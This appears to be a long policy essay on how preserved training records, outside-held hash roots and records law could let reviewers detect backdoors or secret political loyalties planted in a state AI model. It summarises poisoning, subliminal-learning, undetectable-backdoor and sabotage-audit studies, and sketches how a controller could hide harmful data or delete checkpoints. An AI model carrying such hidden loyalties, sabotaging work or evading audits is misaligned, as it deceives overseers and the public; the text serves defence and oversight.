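In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents an attacker would need to plant a hidden behavior. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. A hundred documents were never enough, but 250 worked at every size, even though the largest models trained on more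 than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text.

In the fictional program, 250 poisoned documents would be one in every 4.3 million documents, or 0.000023 percent. The poisoned documents in the experiment were longer than average, at 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them would make up about 0.00004 percent of the program's 1.1 trillion tokens.

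Reviewers could still find such a small share of documents. Suppose a filter flags all 250 harmful documents and also flags one harmless document in 10,000 by mistake. The reviewers would receive about 107,000 false alarms, or about 430 for each harmful document. One person could read them all in about 45 working weeks, and a team could do it in a month or two. This works only if the filter can recognize the harmful documents, which would have been easy in the experiment because each one switched to random characters partway through.

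The figure of 250 applies to very simple behavior. Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behavior. A loyalty probably takes much more data. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, a backdoor with a fixed phrase needed fewer than 900 fine-tuning examples, whereas loyalty to a politician needed the full set of about 60,000. If the fictional controller needed that many in pretraining, one document in 18,000 would be harmful, so the reviewer would be far more likely to come across some.

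Later training may also weaken the effect of the harmful documents. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German, but they did not test whether their backdoors survive the fine-tuning that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examined a subtler attack, which makes models prefer one name over another. After fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, but models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15 percent. However, Banerjee and Aarne cite a study of 24 models in which the larger ones learned malicious behavior from poisoned data more quickly. Nobody can yet predict from these results how a model with a trillion parameters would respond.

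The fine-tuning data deserve the reviewer's closest reading because they contain far fewer documents and less training follows that could weaken their effect. Souly and colleagues also poisoned the fine-tuning data of a model with 8 billion parameters, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

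Souly and colleagues found that when poisoned documents made up a large part of each batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor. They suspect that the poison has to appear in a certain number of separate training steps. They did not test putting it all in a single step, which is where random replay is least likely to catch it. If they are right, a controller would have to spread the harmful documents out, and a reviewer who can replay only a random sample of the training would be more likely to catch some.

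### Data that looks harmless

Some training data can pass on a trait without containing anything a reader could object to. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment with which Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then fine-tune a second model, the student, on thousands of these lists, so a reviewer with a perfect record of its training would see only lists of numbers. Yet after this training, the student names the cat as its favorite animal more often than before.

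This effect, called subliminal learning, is strongest when the teacher and student start out as the same model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) measured it in pairs of small models that varied in how closely they were related. A run counted as successful if the student ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group. The table gives the median increase for successful runs, in percentage points.

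| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Increase in preference |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different order of data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

The first three rows come from models with 160 million parameters. The effect between unrelated models was usually tiny, but the largest increase for a pair with different starting weights and data order was 61 points. Tang and colleagues also cite two studies from 2026 in which preferences passed between model families through text that the researchers had filtered. The text was ordinary prose, which would make up most of a state program's dataset.

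Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they updated all of the student's weights instead of only a small adapter. The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50 percent of its answers when given the same instructions as in training, but in 13 percent when given none, compared with 9 percent before training. Tang and colleagues did find the effect after updating all the weights, though only in a model with 160 million parameters. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original result and extended it to chess moves and new traits, including preferences for particular actors and politicians. The effect varied in strength across traits, and one of the models tested hardly showed it.

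All of these experiments concern simple preferences. They do not show that number lists could carry a much more complicated disposition, such as shading intelligence summaries in one official's favor. But a program also can't rely on rewriting its data to remove any hidden traits. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models often picked up the trait even from paraphrased data.

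Statistical tests might work better than reading. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number occurred as often as it had in the teacher's. In one family of models, the random lists still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect, so the frequencies carried much of the signal. A reviewer could compare such frequencies with those from a model she trusts. But in another family, the random lists passed on only 5 to 36 percent, and she would have to look for another pattern.

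Here the record of where the data came from is more useful than the data itself. If the training transcript names the teacher model that wrote each text, the reviewer can question that model directly, and its answers may reveal the preference openly. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the strength of the teacher's preference was a good but imperfect guide to how much the student picked up. Two teachers with about equally strong biases could pass on very different amounts, depending on where the biased statements appeared in their own training documents. Tang and colleagues therefore recommend examining the teacher's training data as well, which the reviewer can do only if someone also kept the teacher's training record.

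A list of documents may not include the data that passes a trait from teacher to student. In another of their experiments, the student wrote the training text itself, and the teacher only supplied a probability for each possible next word. Software had screened the text for the animal, but the student still acquired the preference. For this kind of training, the program would have to log the teacher's probabilities, or the exact teacher and software needed to recalculate them.

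The fictional controller who chooses documents that each pass inspection could also exploit ordinary generalization. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* cites work on backdoors that arise because a model draws a general conclusion from examples that are each harmless. Inspectors looking for such a plan have to consider what a model would learn from the documents together, which a filter that scores one document at a time cannot do.

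### Hidden behavior without harmful inputs

A model can also behave in ways that nobody intended and that no particular document explains. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions the case of Grok 4, a widely used model that consulted the views of Elon Musk, who runs the company that made it, before answering some politically sensitive questions. The company called the behavior unintended and attributed it to the model's information about who had built it. A state model with information about which ministry built it might look up the minister's opinions in the same way. Nief and colleagues mention another example, in which models fine-tuned on a narrow task misbehaved in many unrelated situations.

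A controller can also obtain a favorable model by selection. Suppose the staff train five candidates on the same honest data with different random seeds, and one describes the controller more warmly than the others. If the controller picks that one, the record of its training will contain nothing improper. The bias would probably be slight, since it arose by chance. A reviewer can discover the choice only if the record includes the rejected candidates.

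A mathematical proof also shows that clean data and an honest calculation do not guarantee a clean model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. They proved that a dishonest trainer can produce a classifier that works normally, but whose decisions the trainer can change at will by slightly altering the input with the help of a secret key. Without the key, nobody with a feasible amount of computing power can distinguish the classifier from an honest one, even with all its weights and training data. The trainer runs the standard procedure faithfully on the data supplied and tampers only with the random numbers it uses.

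The strongest version of the proof covers only two simple kinds of classifier, which compute many random features of the input and then learn how to weigh them. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of which modern cryptography relies on, are too hard for any computer to solve. For classifiers in general, Goldwasser and colleagues proved a weaker result, which guarantees that the backdoor is hidden from people who can only query the model but not from those who can examine its weights. Neither result shows that anyone could hide a backdoor in a large language model by tampering with random numbers alone. But the proof still refutes the general claim that a model trained without harmful data has no hidden behavior.

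Replaying a training run would not expose a backdoor planted by tampering with its random numbers, because an exact replay repeats the recorded calculation and produces the same hash. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not help, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the tampered numbers are hard to distinguish from honest ones. The reviewer therefore has to know where the numbers came from as well as what they were.

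Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure them. The person who checks the training can supply the numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, provided that at least one is honest. A state program could easily adopt the joint method. After the staff commit to their data and code, each outside witness picks a random number, r, and publishes a commitment to it. Once all the commitments are public, the witnesses reveal their numbers, and the program calculates its seed:

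s = H( r1 ‖ r2 ‖ … ‖ rn )

The starting weights and every other random choice in the run then follow from s. If even one witness picked an unpredictable number and kept it secret until the others had committed to theirs, the controller could not have steered the result. A witness could still refuse to reveal a number after seeing the other numbers, so the program needs a rule for that case, such as logging the refusal and repeating the draw without that witness. The exchange takes a few hundred bytes. This method does not help when training starts from a contractor's model.

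This arrangement also assumes that the training procedure was fixed before anyone drew the numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that verification is much harder when the suspect also supplies the expertise and designs the procedure. The fictional controller's staff do both, so somebody has to read their code.

A more recent theorem, in Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), shows that a reviewer can sometimes reconstruct the rule that determines which inputs trigger a backdoor. The theorem applies when the rule reaches the model only through training examples, which show the malicious response for triggers and a normal one for everything else, and the reviewer has as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Because the attacker's training procedure learned the rule from such examples, the reviewer can run the same procedure on hers. If a rule is too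 hard for anyone to learn, training cannot plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

The theorem requires that the starting weights, settings and random numbers do not depend on the trigger, and having outside witnesses draw the random numbers would help ensure this. It also assumes that the reviewer has labeled examples of the trigger. A complete record contains the attacker's examples, but the reviewer has to pick them out from a billion other documents. Kaneko's result is therefore most useful after the reviewer has found suspicious data and wants to know what would set the behavior off, and it does not help her notice that a backdoor exists.

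### Auditors with and without the training data

A perfect record does not prove that a model is harmless, but it may help auditors discover that one is harmful. The best-known test is a 2025 auditing experiment by Anthropic researchers. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, one group trained a language model with a hidden objective, to exploit known biases in the program that scored its answers during training. Other teams, who did not know the objective, then audited the model using methods that included testing its behavior, examining its internal workings and analyzing its training data.

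*AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. The Google DeepMind report attributes their success largely to samples of the training data, and says that the team without data failed. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that this team could only query the model, like most outside auditors, while the successful teams also had the weights. The result therefore does not show how much the data helped and how much the weights did. It also comes from only four teams and one model. Still, a full training record would give a reviewer both the data and the weights, when the reviewer might otherwise have neither.

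Auditors can succeed by questioning alone if the model does not hide its aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an auditor five models, three of which tended to sabotage work for Anthropic. An automated agent tested all five and produced about 2,100 transcripts. The auditor had two hours to review the results and identified every model correctly, with more than 97 percent confidence about the saboteurs. The agent's own summaries and scores would have exposed only one of the three, because averaging hid the evidence from single conversations. However, none of these models had learned to conceal its sabotage, as the fictional controller would want its model to do.

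*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* more directly compares audits with and without the training data, for a political loyalty. The study used models whose fine-tuning data contained three different shares of poisoned conversations. Auditors without the data tried five ways of questioning each model, with 30 answers for each. In the audits with the data, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, read 100 random conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying they were from 1 to 5. The last column shows how many of the conversations with the top rating were poisoned.

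| Poisoned share | No data, politician unknown | No data, politician known | With data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0% detected | at most 3.3% | 5 of 7 |
| 6.25% | 0% detected | at most 3.3% | 3 of 5 |
| 3.125% | 0% detected | 0% detected | 1 of 3 |

Without the data, the auditors detected nothing, even after they learned the conditions under which the loyalty appeared. Knowing the politician's name helped only slightly. A reviewer of a state model would usually have an obvious suspect, the controller, but judging by these figures, a name alone would help her little.

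The results with data are better, but they come from very small samples. A random hundred conversations would contain about 12, 6 or 3 poisoned ones, and the monitor gave its top rating to roughly a third to a half of the poisoned ones. It also gave that rating to two harmless conversations in each hundred. At that 2 percent false alarm rate, the fictional program's pretraining data would produce more than 20 million false alarms, mixed in with perhaps 100 of the 250 poisoned documents.

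The same monitor could be useful for fine-tuning. A 300-step stage uses about 3.2 million documents, so 60,000 poisoned ones would be 1.9 percent of the total, not far below the lowest share in the study. If the monitor performed as well as it did there, more than a quarter of the documents it flagged would be poisoned, and a few hours of reading would probably reveal the pattern. However, the poisoned conversations in the study were conspicuous because they encouraged users to take extreme action on a politician's behalf. According to the study, better-disguised data could escape such monitoring.

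Even a reviewer who suspects the right loyalty needs something to compare the model with. When the auditors knew both the politician and the conditions, they could bring out loyal-looking behavior in the trained models, but also in ordinary ones. The smallest ordinary model produced it in 70 percent of the automated audits. Reviewers can repeat the test with other names. When the auditors had full knowledge, their questions brought out the behavior in 18 percent of answers for the correct politician and in 4 to 8 percent for four others. A training record also lets reviewers compare the finished model with its earlier checkpoints.

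### What a record makes possible years later

Anthropic considers poisoning somewhat easier to defend against than to carry out, because the attacker has to choose the harmful data before anyone inspects it. As long as the data is still available, the reviewer can scan it with every new detection tool, including tools that did not exist when the controller checked which documents would pass. A model with a billion parameters could process the whole fictional dataset with about one three-thousandth of the computation used in the original training run, which would take about 50 minutes on the program's machines.

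If the reviewer learns what triggers a hidden behavior, perhaps from a former employee, she can look for the checkpoint where it first appeared. She tests checkpoint 500 first. If the behavior is already there, she tests checkpoint 250, and otherwise checkpoint 750, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten tests are enough to search all 1,000 checkpoints. The search could mislead her if the behavior faded and later returned, so she should also test some checkpoints outside the narrowed range.

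The harmful data may come from well before the checkpoint she finds. In Anthropic's charts for the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the gibberish appeared only after the models had seen more than 100 poisoned documents. With 250 in total, this happened a little over halfway through training. If the fictional controller had spread 250 documents evenly over the run, only one interval in four would contain one, and the interval just before the behavior appeared would probably contain none. In fine-tuning, the harmful examples are closer together, so the checkpoint is likely to be a better guide to where they are.

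When the reviewer doesn't know the trigger, she can compare the checkpoints before and after a suspicious stage. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest based on this kind of comparison, in which one team trains two similar models, one of them partly on data with a hidden harmful behavior, and another team has to identify that model. A real program's checkpoints are harder to compare because each stage also teaches the model many legitimate things.

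It may be possible to separate a hidden trait from legitimate learning if several stages carry the same trait. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes averaging the changes to the weights:

average change = (Δ1 + Δ2 + … + Δn) / n

where each Δ is the difference between the weights after and before training on one dataset. What the model learned from a single dataset, such as programming or conversation, tends to cancel out in the average, while a trait that every dataset passed on remains. This works under the assumptions that the trait is present in every change, more consistently than any skill, and that the model doesn't need it for any of the tasks. It might suit a program that used one biased model to write the data for many fine-tuning stages. It would not find a loyalty that came from a single stage.

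Data attribution works in the other direction, from a suspicious answer back to the documents that made it more likely. A training step on document d changes the weights by −η · g(d), where g(d) is the slope of the error on that document. If g(q) is the slope of the error on the suspicious answer, the same step changes the model's error on that answer by roughly

−η · g(d) · g(q)

where the dot between the slopes means multiplying them weight by weight and adding up the results. A large negative number means that the document pushed the model towards the answer. Adding up these numbers for every step that used the document gives its score, and the reviewer then reads the documents with the most negative scores. She needs the checkpoints, the order of the data and the size of each step, all of which the transcript contains.

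The formula is only approximate. In the earlier example of a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, one training step with η = 0.1 and a slope of 3 lowered the weight from 2 to 1.7. For a test question with x = 1 and y = 1, the slope is 1, so the formula predicts that the error will fall by 0.3, but it actually falls by 0.255. Such discrepancies can add up over many steps and a trillion weights, and the optimizer's running averages complicate the sum further. Calculating a slope for every document would also take about as much computation as the original training, so the reviewer would normally search only fine-tuning data or documents that a filter had flagged. The method is least promising for subliminal learning, where thousands of number lists may each contribute very little.

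To test whether the suspect documents caused the behavior, she can retrain the model without them. If they first appear at step 90,000, she starts from the checkpoint just before, replaces them with harmless documents of similar length, and keeps everything else the same. This would take ten days on the program's original machines, while rerunning a fine-tuning stage would take hours. If the behavior does not return, the documents were probably necessary for it. If it does, other data or something in the earlier checkpoint must be able to produce it. She should repeat the test with different harmless replacements, because small changes to a training run can affect the result by chance. If the program derived its random seed from its dataset, she must also reuse the old seed, since a new one would reorder all the documents.

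Retraining can also repair the model. A new government could restart from a checkpoint saved before the suspect data came in, which would preserve most of an expensive training run. Without that checkpoint, it would have to repeat the whole run or keep using a model it did not trust.

Finally, the record can identify the people who approved the suspect data and the finished model, though their signatures do not show that they knew what the data would do. If the program also kept the candidate models it rejected, the reviewer can test them for the same behavior. If only the chosen model favors the controller, investigators would know whom to question about the choice and which test results to show them.

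## Who keeps the records when the government is under review

Replays, attestations and proofs all need someone the controller cannot overrule, whether a witness who countersigns the log, an auditor with her own computer, or an inspector with a clearance. Whether they have records to check depends on custody, the legal and physical control over a record. Custody includes the powers to write entries, hold the log's roots, read the contents, and order their destruction. A law can give each power to a different office, but in most governments the department that runs the program would have all four by default.

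### When the controller has all four powers

Suppose the fictional controller wants to remove 250 harmful documents from the dataset five years after training. The staff swap them for harmless ones and recalculate the tree of hashes, which takes a little over an hour. The only copy of the old root is on the program's own server, so they can overwrite it, and they do.

The saved checkpoints could still expose the controller, because a reviewer who replayed the altered intervals would not arrive at them. The controller therefore orders the staff to delete every checkpoint except the last, citing the cost of storage. The reviewer finds a complete dataset, a root that matches it and one set of weights. The cryptography has worked correctly, but it shows only that the dataset matches the root, and the controller supplied both. To check that the weights came from this dataset, she would have to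 repeat the entire run, and with standard software, repeating even an honest run would not produce the same weights.

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a close precedent from American history. Presidents had always owned their records, and soon after Richard Nixon resigned, he and the head of the General Services Administration agreed that more than 40 million pages and hundreds of Oval Office recordings would go to California in Nixon's custody. The agreement allowed the recordings to be destroyed eventually. Congress quickly passed a law that gave the government possession of the papers and recordings, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1977.

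### Roots in the hands of people who cannot read the record

Now suppose a law requires the program to send each night's root to the legislature's auditor, a court and the agency's inspector general, an official who investigates the agency from within. Over the 100-day run, each receives 3,200 bytes, which fit on a few printed pages. If the staff salt the entries, the roots reveal nothing about the data, so the holders do not need security clearances. The controller can still swap the 250 documents, but the new root will not match the copies the three holders have.

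Each of these holders could fail in a different way. An inspector general knows the agency well, but a President can dismiss inspectors general, as Donald Trump did with about 17 of them in January 2025. The legislature's auditor answers to the legislature, which the controller's party may dominate. A court is harder to influence, but it acts only when somebody brings a case. Using several holders is therefore safer than looking for the ideal one.

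As with any log witnesses, readers should require enough signatures that the controller cannot maintain two rival logs with the help of only one dishonest holder. If four of five holders must sign, at least three would have to be dishonest for both logs to get enough signatures, and the log could continue if one holder was absent.

Holding a root doesn't give anyone the power to stop the destruction of the files. The outside holders would need a veto over that, and preferably a copy of the most important files. They can store a copy without being able to read it if the program encrypts the files and divides the key among them. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. In its simplest form, the key is the height of a straight line at x = 0, for example

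height = 7 + 3x

where 7 is the key and 3 is a random slope. The three holders receive the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them can work out that the line rises by 3 at each step and follow it back to 7. A single holder doesn't know the slope, so the key could be any number. Real systems use enormous numbers and keep only the remainder after division by a prime number, so that one share reveals nothing at all.

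The fictional dataset is about 4.4 terabytes, so an encrypted copy would fit on one hard drive in a court's safe. The last ten checkpoints would fill five drives. The full 12 petabytes would probably have to stay in the program's building, behind a door that opens only with keys from two institutions. Because the controller could deposit meaningless data, an inspector with a clearance should use the holders' shares to decrypt a few random parts on the day of the deposit and check them against the root.

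### What American records law already requires

In the United States, the Federal Records Act of 1950 requires agencies to create and keep adequate documentation of their decisions and essential transactions. Agency policies must, among other things, help officials' successors in office and allow proper scrutiny by Congress, so the records are already meant partly for later reviewers.

On August 21, 2026, the National Archives issued a memo titled *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, according to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). The memo is mainly about employees who use chatbots to research, summarize and draft, but some of its examples are relevant to training.

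| Material | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Algorithms, models or code written by or for the agency | Record |
| Copies of agency records used to train AI | Record |
| Commercial software that the agency has not significantly modified | Not a record |
| Purchased data that the agency must return to the vendor after training | Not a record |
| Logs of employees' questions to an AI system | A record once the agency captures and uses them for official business, such as an investigation |
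| Weights, checkpoints, order of the data, random seeds | Not mentioned |

A model that an agency trained itself is therefore very likely a record, and it would be odd to count the model but not its weights. It is less clear whether a company's model becomes a record when an agency fine-tunes it. The National Archives counts a commercial product as a record if the agency has modified it so much "that the coding is unique". Fine-tuning changes the weights but may leave the code unchanged, so a controller's lawyers could argue that the result is still commercial software.

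The exception for returned data is a more serious gap. A controller could get the harmful documents from a friendly vendor under a contract that requires their return, then lawfully send them back when training ended. If an outside office held the dataset's root, the reviewer could at least tell that documents were missing and ask the vendor for them.

An agency may destroy a record only under a schedule approved by the National Archives. The general schedules do not yet cover records about AI training, including datasets kept only for that purpose, so an agency must keep these records indefinitely until it has its own approved schedule.

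However, the general schedules allow quick disposal of two kinds of record. A transitory record is one the agency needs for less than 180 days. An intermediary record is one used to create a later record, and the agency may destroy it as soon as the later one exists. The staff of the fictional program use checkpoint 411 to create checkpoint 412. A literal reading of the rule would let them delete each checkpoint once they had saved the next, and nobody could then replay the run. It seems more natural to treat checkpoints as records about training, which no general schedule covers. But the memo leaves it mainly to each agency to decide what counts as a record, so in a state program the controller's own department would decide first. The National Archives, which approves the schedules, is also part of the executive branch.

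### If the White House runs the program

The President's own records fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made them public property. The Federal Records Act has never applied to them. According to the Congressional Research Service, the sitting President is solely responsible for keeping the records and controlling access to them, and may destroy them only in narrow circumstances. When the President leaves office, the Archivist of the United States takes over. The public must then wait at least 5 years for access, and up to 12 for some categories. Courts, congressional committees and the new President can obtain records sooner if they meet certain conditions.

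A training program inside the White House would thus leave one person in charge of writing, holding and reading the record for up to eight years. The law would clearly restrain only the fourth power, destroying the record, and the executive branch now disputes that limit too. On April 1, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions normally bind the executive branch, declared the whole Act unconstitutional and concluded that the President need not obey it.

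American Oversight, a watchdog group, and the American Historical Association sued. On May 20, Judge John D. Bates ruled that the White House must keep following the Presidential Records Act (Bloomberg Government, *White House Officials Must Comply with Presidential Records Act*, 2026). According to American Oversight, the order applies to everyone who advises the President, and to the staff of the National Security Council, the DOGE Service and the White House Office. At the appeal hearing in October, the judges were skeptical of the administration's case. Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim* describes them searching for any limit on the President's authority over work documents, and Hallas (2026) gives a similar account in *Appeals court questions Trump push to own presidential records*. News outlets had reported no decision by early December.

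In 1977 the Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that Nixon's records would stay within the executive branch, with its own archivists. Drafters of a law on training records could make the same argument if the law sent Congress's auditor a 32-byte root each night, because the contents would not move, but they would lose it if the law gave Congress the contents of a secret record. The Congressional Research Service draws a related distinction, criticizing the Justice Department's opinion for treating a law about preserving records as one about giving Congress access to them.

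It also points to a source of authority that the opinion did not address, the constitutional clause that lets Congress make rules for federal property. This clause might support a law on training records even better than one on presidential papers, because there is no tradition of officials personally owning the government's hard drives and model weights.

### Secrecy and the auditors' right to look

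The legal definition of a federal record has no exception for classified files, so classifying a file does not release an agency from keeping it, but it does limit who can read it. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to hide violations of law or avoid embarrassment. But the officials who might have something to hide are often the first to apply that rule, and the executive branch also decides who receives a security clearance.

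Inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) both have some right to examine an agency's internal work. As Hastings-Woodhouse notes, the Inspector General Act of 1978 gives inspectors general access to their agency's records and the power to issue subpoenas and investigate what whistleblowers tell them. The GAO, which works for Congress, examines how agencies spend public money.

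Both rights have limits that matter for a secret model. The Secretary of Defense can stop the department's inspector general from pursuing an investigation that involves intelligence or sensitive operational plans, though Congress must then be told. The GAO can sue an agency that withholds records, but not when the records concern activities the President has designated as foreign intelligence. A controller could probably fit much of a military model's training under one of these exceptions.

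A right of access also helps only if the files exist. An inspector general may demand the list of documents used in steps 41,101 to 41,200, but she will get nothing if the program never made one. The duty to document "essential transactions" might cover the choice of a dataset or the approval of a finished model, but probably no one would read it as covering random seeds. A law that only strengthened the auditors would therefore omit the more basic requirement, a duty to write the training transcript.

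### Audits without a preserved record

Published proposals barely address that duty. Banerjee and Aarne come closest, calling for write-once storage, copies of the data in separate locations, a log of every filter and change applied to it, and signed checkpoints with details of how each was made. They also want dataset changes to require approval from several people. But they address these measures to the developer and propose that the US government encourage them through voluntary standards.

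This would not be enough against a controller, for reasons their own analysis suggests. They warn that senior executives at AI companies can often override security controls, explain away unusual access and influence internal reviews. The head of a state program would have the same advantages and could also classify the results.

Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* would also require an unalterable trail of approvals whenever an organization switches its main model. Independent teams would sign off on the change, and outsiders would regularly audit the process. Banerjee expects that an AI able to plant loyalties in its successors could also forge a software project's history of changes. Development programs increasingly leave record-keeping to AI agents, so the software that writes the log could itself be loyal to the controller. Roots held outside would prevent that software from revising old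 entries, but not from writing false new ones.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and several partner agencies issued guidance on AI data security, advising organizations to track where their data came from in a signed, append-only ledger of changes. This is good advice for catching an intruder, but an agency could follow it fully and still keep the ledger, the roots and the keys in one department.

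Proposals that take conflicts of interest within government more seriously tend to focus on people and tests. In the centralized AGI project that Hastings-Woodhouse describes, a special inspector general might lead the internal audit, and a separate team would estimate risks. At four kinds of checkpoint (before pretraining, after pretraining, before internal use, and before the model received wider permissions), the technical staff would have to argue to the project's board that it was safe to continue. The sections on the board and on auditing do not provide for preserving a training record, so the board would largely depend on what the staff chose to present.

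Adding one would be easy. The board could refuse to vote until an outside holder confirmed that it had received the roots for the previous stage. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, one of the models Hastings-Woodhouse offers for the board, might also suit the holders of the roots. It has up to five Senate-confirmed members, no more than three of them from one party. The Department of Energy must let it into nuclear weapons facilities and respond to its recommendations, but does not have to accept them.

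The Foundation for American Innovation wants Congress to set up an evaluator in the GAO or in a new body outside the executive's control. It would test the models that government offices use, report to Congress and publish what it could. This proposal also provides for audits without requiring agencies to preserve records. It asks for "adequate access levels" and cites the auditing experiment in which the successful teams had the training data. An evaluator created in 2030 could not examine the training data for a 2027 model if the agency had thrown it away.

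Custody can work very differently when developers don't need secrecy, as with the Swiss public model Apertus. Two federal universities, in Lausanne and Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, training code, intermediate checkpoints and data preparation scripts. Anyone who downloads these files becomes a custodian, and the developers can no longer decide who reads them or destroy every copy.

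Even with open publication, scripts can reproduce a dataset only while their source collections remain available and unchanged, so somebody should also keep the data, or at least its hashes. Files released after training do not show what the developers would have said about the run while it was happening. A published list could also be false unless someone has checked it by replaying part of the training. Still, thousands of people can look for false entries in Apertus, while a classified program may have only a dozen who are allowed to check.

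### When the entries stop

If the fictional controller orders the record-keeping to stop at step 60,000, the outside holders receive roots for 60 nights and then nothing. How much they can conclude from the silence depends on what they had reason to expect. In the language of probability,

odds of concealment after the gap = odds before × P(gap if concealing) / P(gap if honest)

Suppose that before the gap a reviewer thought there was a 1 percent chance that the program was hiding something. If the law requires a root every night, long gaps will be rare in honest programs. If they occur in 2 percent of honest runs and 80 percent of dishonest ones, the gap multiplies the odds of concealment by 40, and the chance rises to about 29 percent, which is still well short of proof. If the program sends roots only when convenient, and 60 percent of honest runs have long gaps, the chance rises to just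 1.3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show that the same gap can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on the schedule.

The gap in the Watergate tapes fits this pattern. A White House tape from June 20, 1972, three days after the break-in, is missing 18 and a half minutes of conversation. The recording system was automatic, so people expected the conversation to be continuous. A judge had the authority to appoint experts, who concluded that someone had erased the tape in at least five separate operations. The gap badly damaged Nixon, but nobody has recovered the words or established who erased them.

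American civil courts apply similar logic to lost electronic files. A judge may presume that the files would have hurt the party that lost them, but only if that party had a duty to keep them and meant to deprive the other side of them.

A law on training records should therefore require the program to send a root every night, even if the only new entry says that no training took place. Otherwise a legitimate pause in training, such as the emergency halt that Hastings-Woodhouse would let any technical employee start, would look the same as an order to stop recording. The program should also log any order to change the record-keeping as an entry, with the name of the person who gave it and a sealed statement of the reasons.

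When a root is sent at the same hour every night, secrecy is no longer a good reason to stop sending it, because its arrival reveals little more than that the program still exists. An emergency also wouldn't usually prevent a computer from sending 32 bytes. A controller with an honest motive could tighten access to the contents of the records and keep sending the roots, so an order to stop the roots as well would be especially suspicious.

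A clever controller would keep issuing roots. The staff could fill the log with commitments to random bytes, and every proof would still pass, because holders who cannot read the entries cannot distinguish real ones from junk. Someone with a clearance therefore has to open a few entries. If an inspector visited every week and picked one of that week's 70 checkpoint entries at random, staff who had switched to junk would be asked for a genuine checkpoint within a week and would be unable to produce it.

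Somebody must also be able to act on what the holders notice. At a minimum, the holders should have the right to ask for an explanation within a few days and to take the matter to a court or a legislative committee. An automatic consequence would be more effective. For example, officials might have to stop using any model with a gap in its record until cleared auditors had replayed the missing part. The controller would then have a reason to resolve the gap, whereas a legislature that had to vote on each one might never act.

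### Objections to keeping such records

Security officials will object that an archive of training records would be a valuable target for spies. Many of the fictional program's 1,000 checkpoints are almost as capable as the finished model, and a thief would need only one of them. The data may include surveillance reports. Even the filters' code is sensitive. Banerjee and Aarne point out that an attacker who knows how a filter works can write poisoned documents that pass it. Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project* and concluded that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI labs.

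The objection is strong against copying everything to a new central archive, but it doesn't apply to sending out roots, which contain nothing worth stealing. Keeping the encrypted dataset in the court's safe adds some risk, since a thief could copy it and wait for the encryption to weaken. It may be reasonable to keep the weights only inside the program's building, under joint lock, and accept that the controller could destroy them by force. If inspectors checked the room regularly, the outside holders would at least learn of the destruction soon.

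The next complaint is that oversight slows the work. Harris and Harris accept that a national project to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, would need checks on the people in charge. But they warn that such checks take time to develop and slow progress, and they believe the United States is in a race with China. Banerjee likewise expects logging and joint approval to make researchers noticeably less productive.

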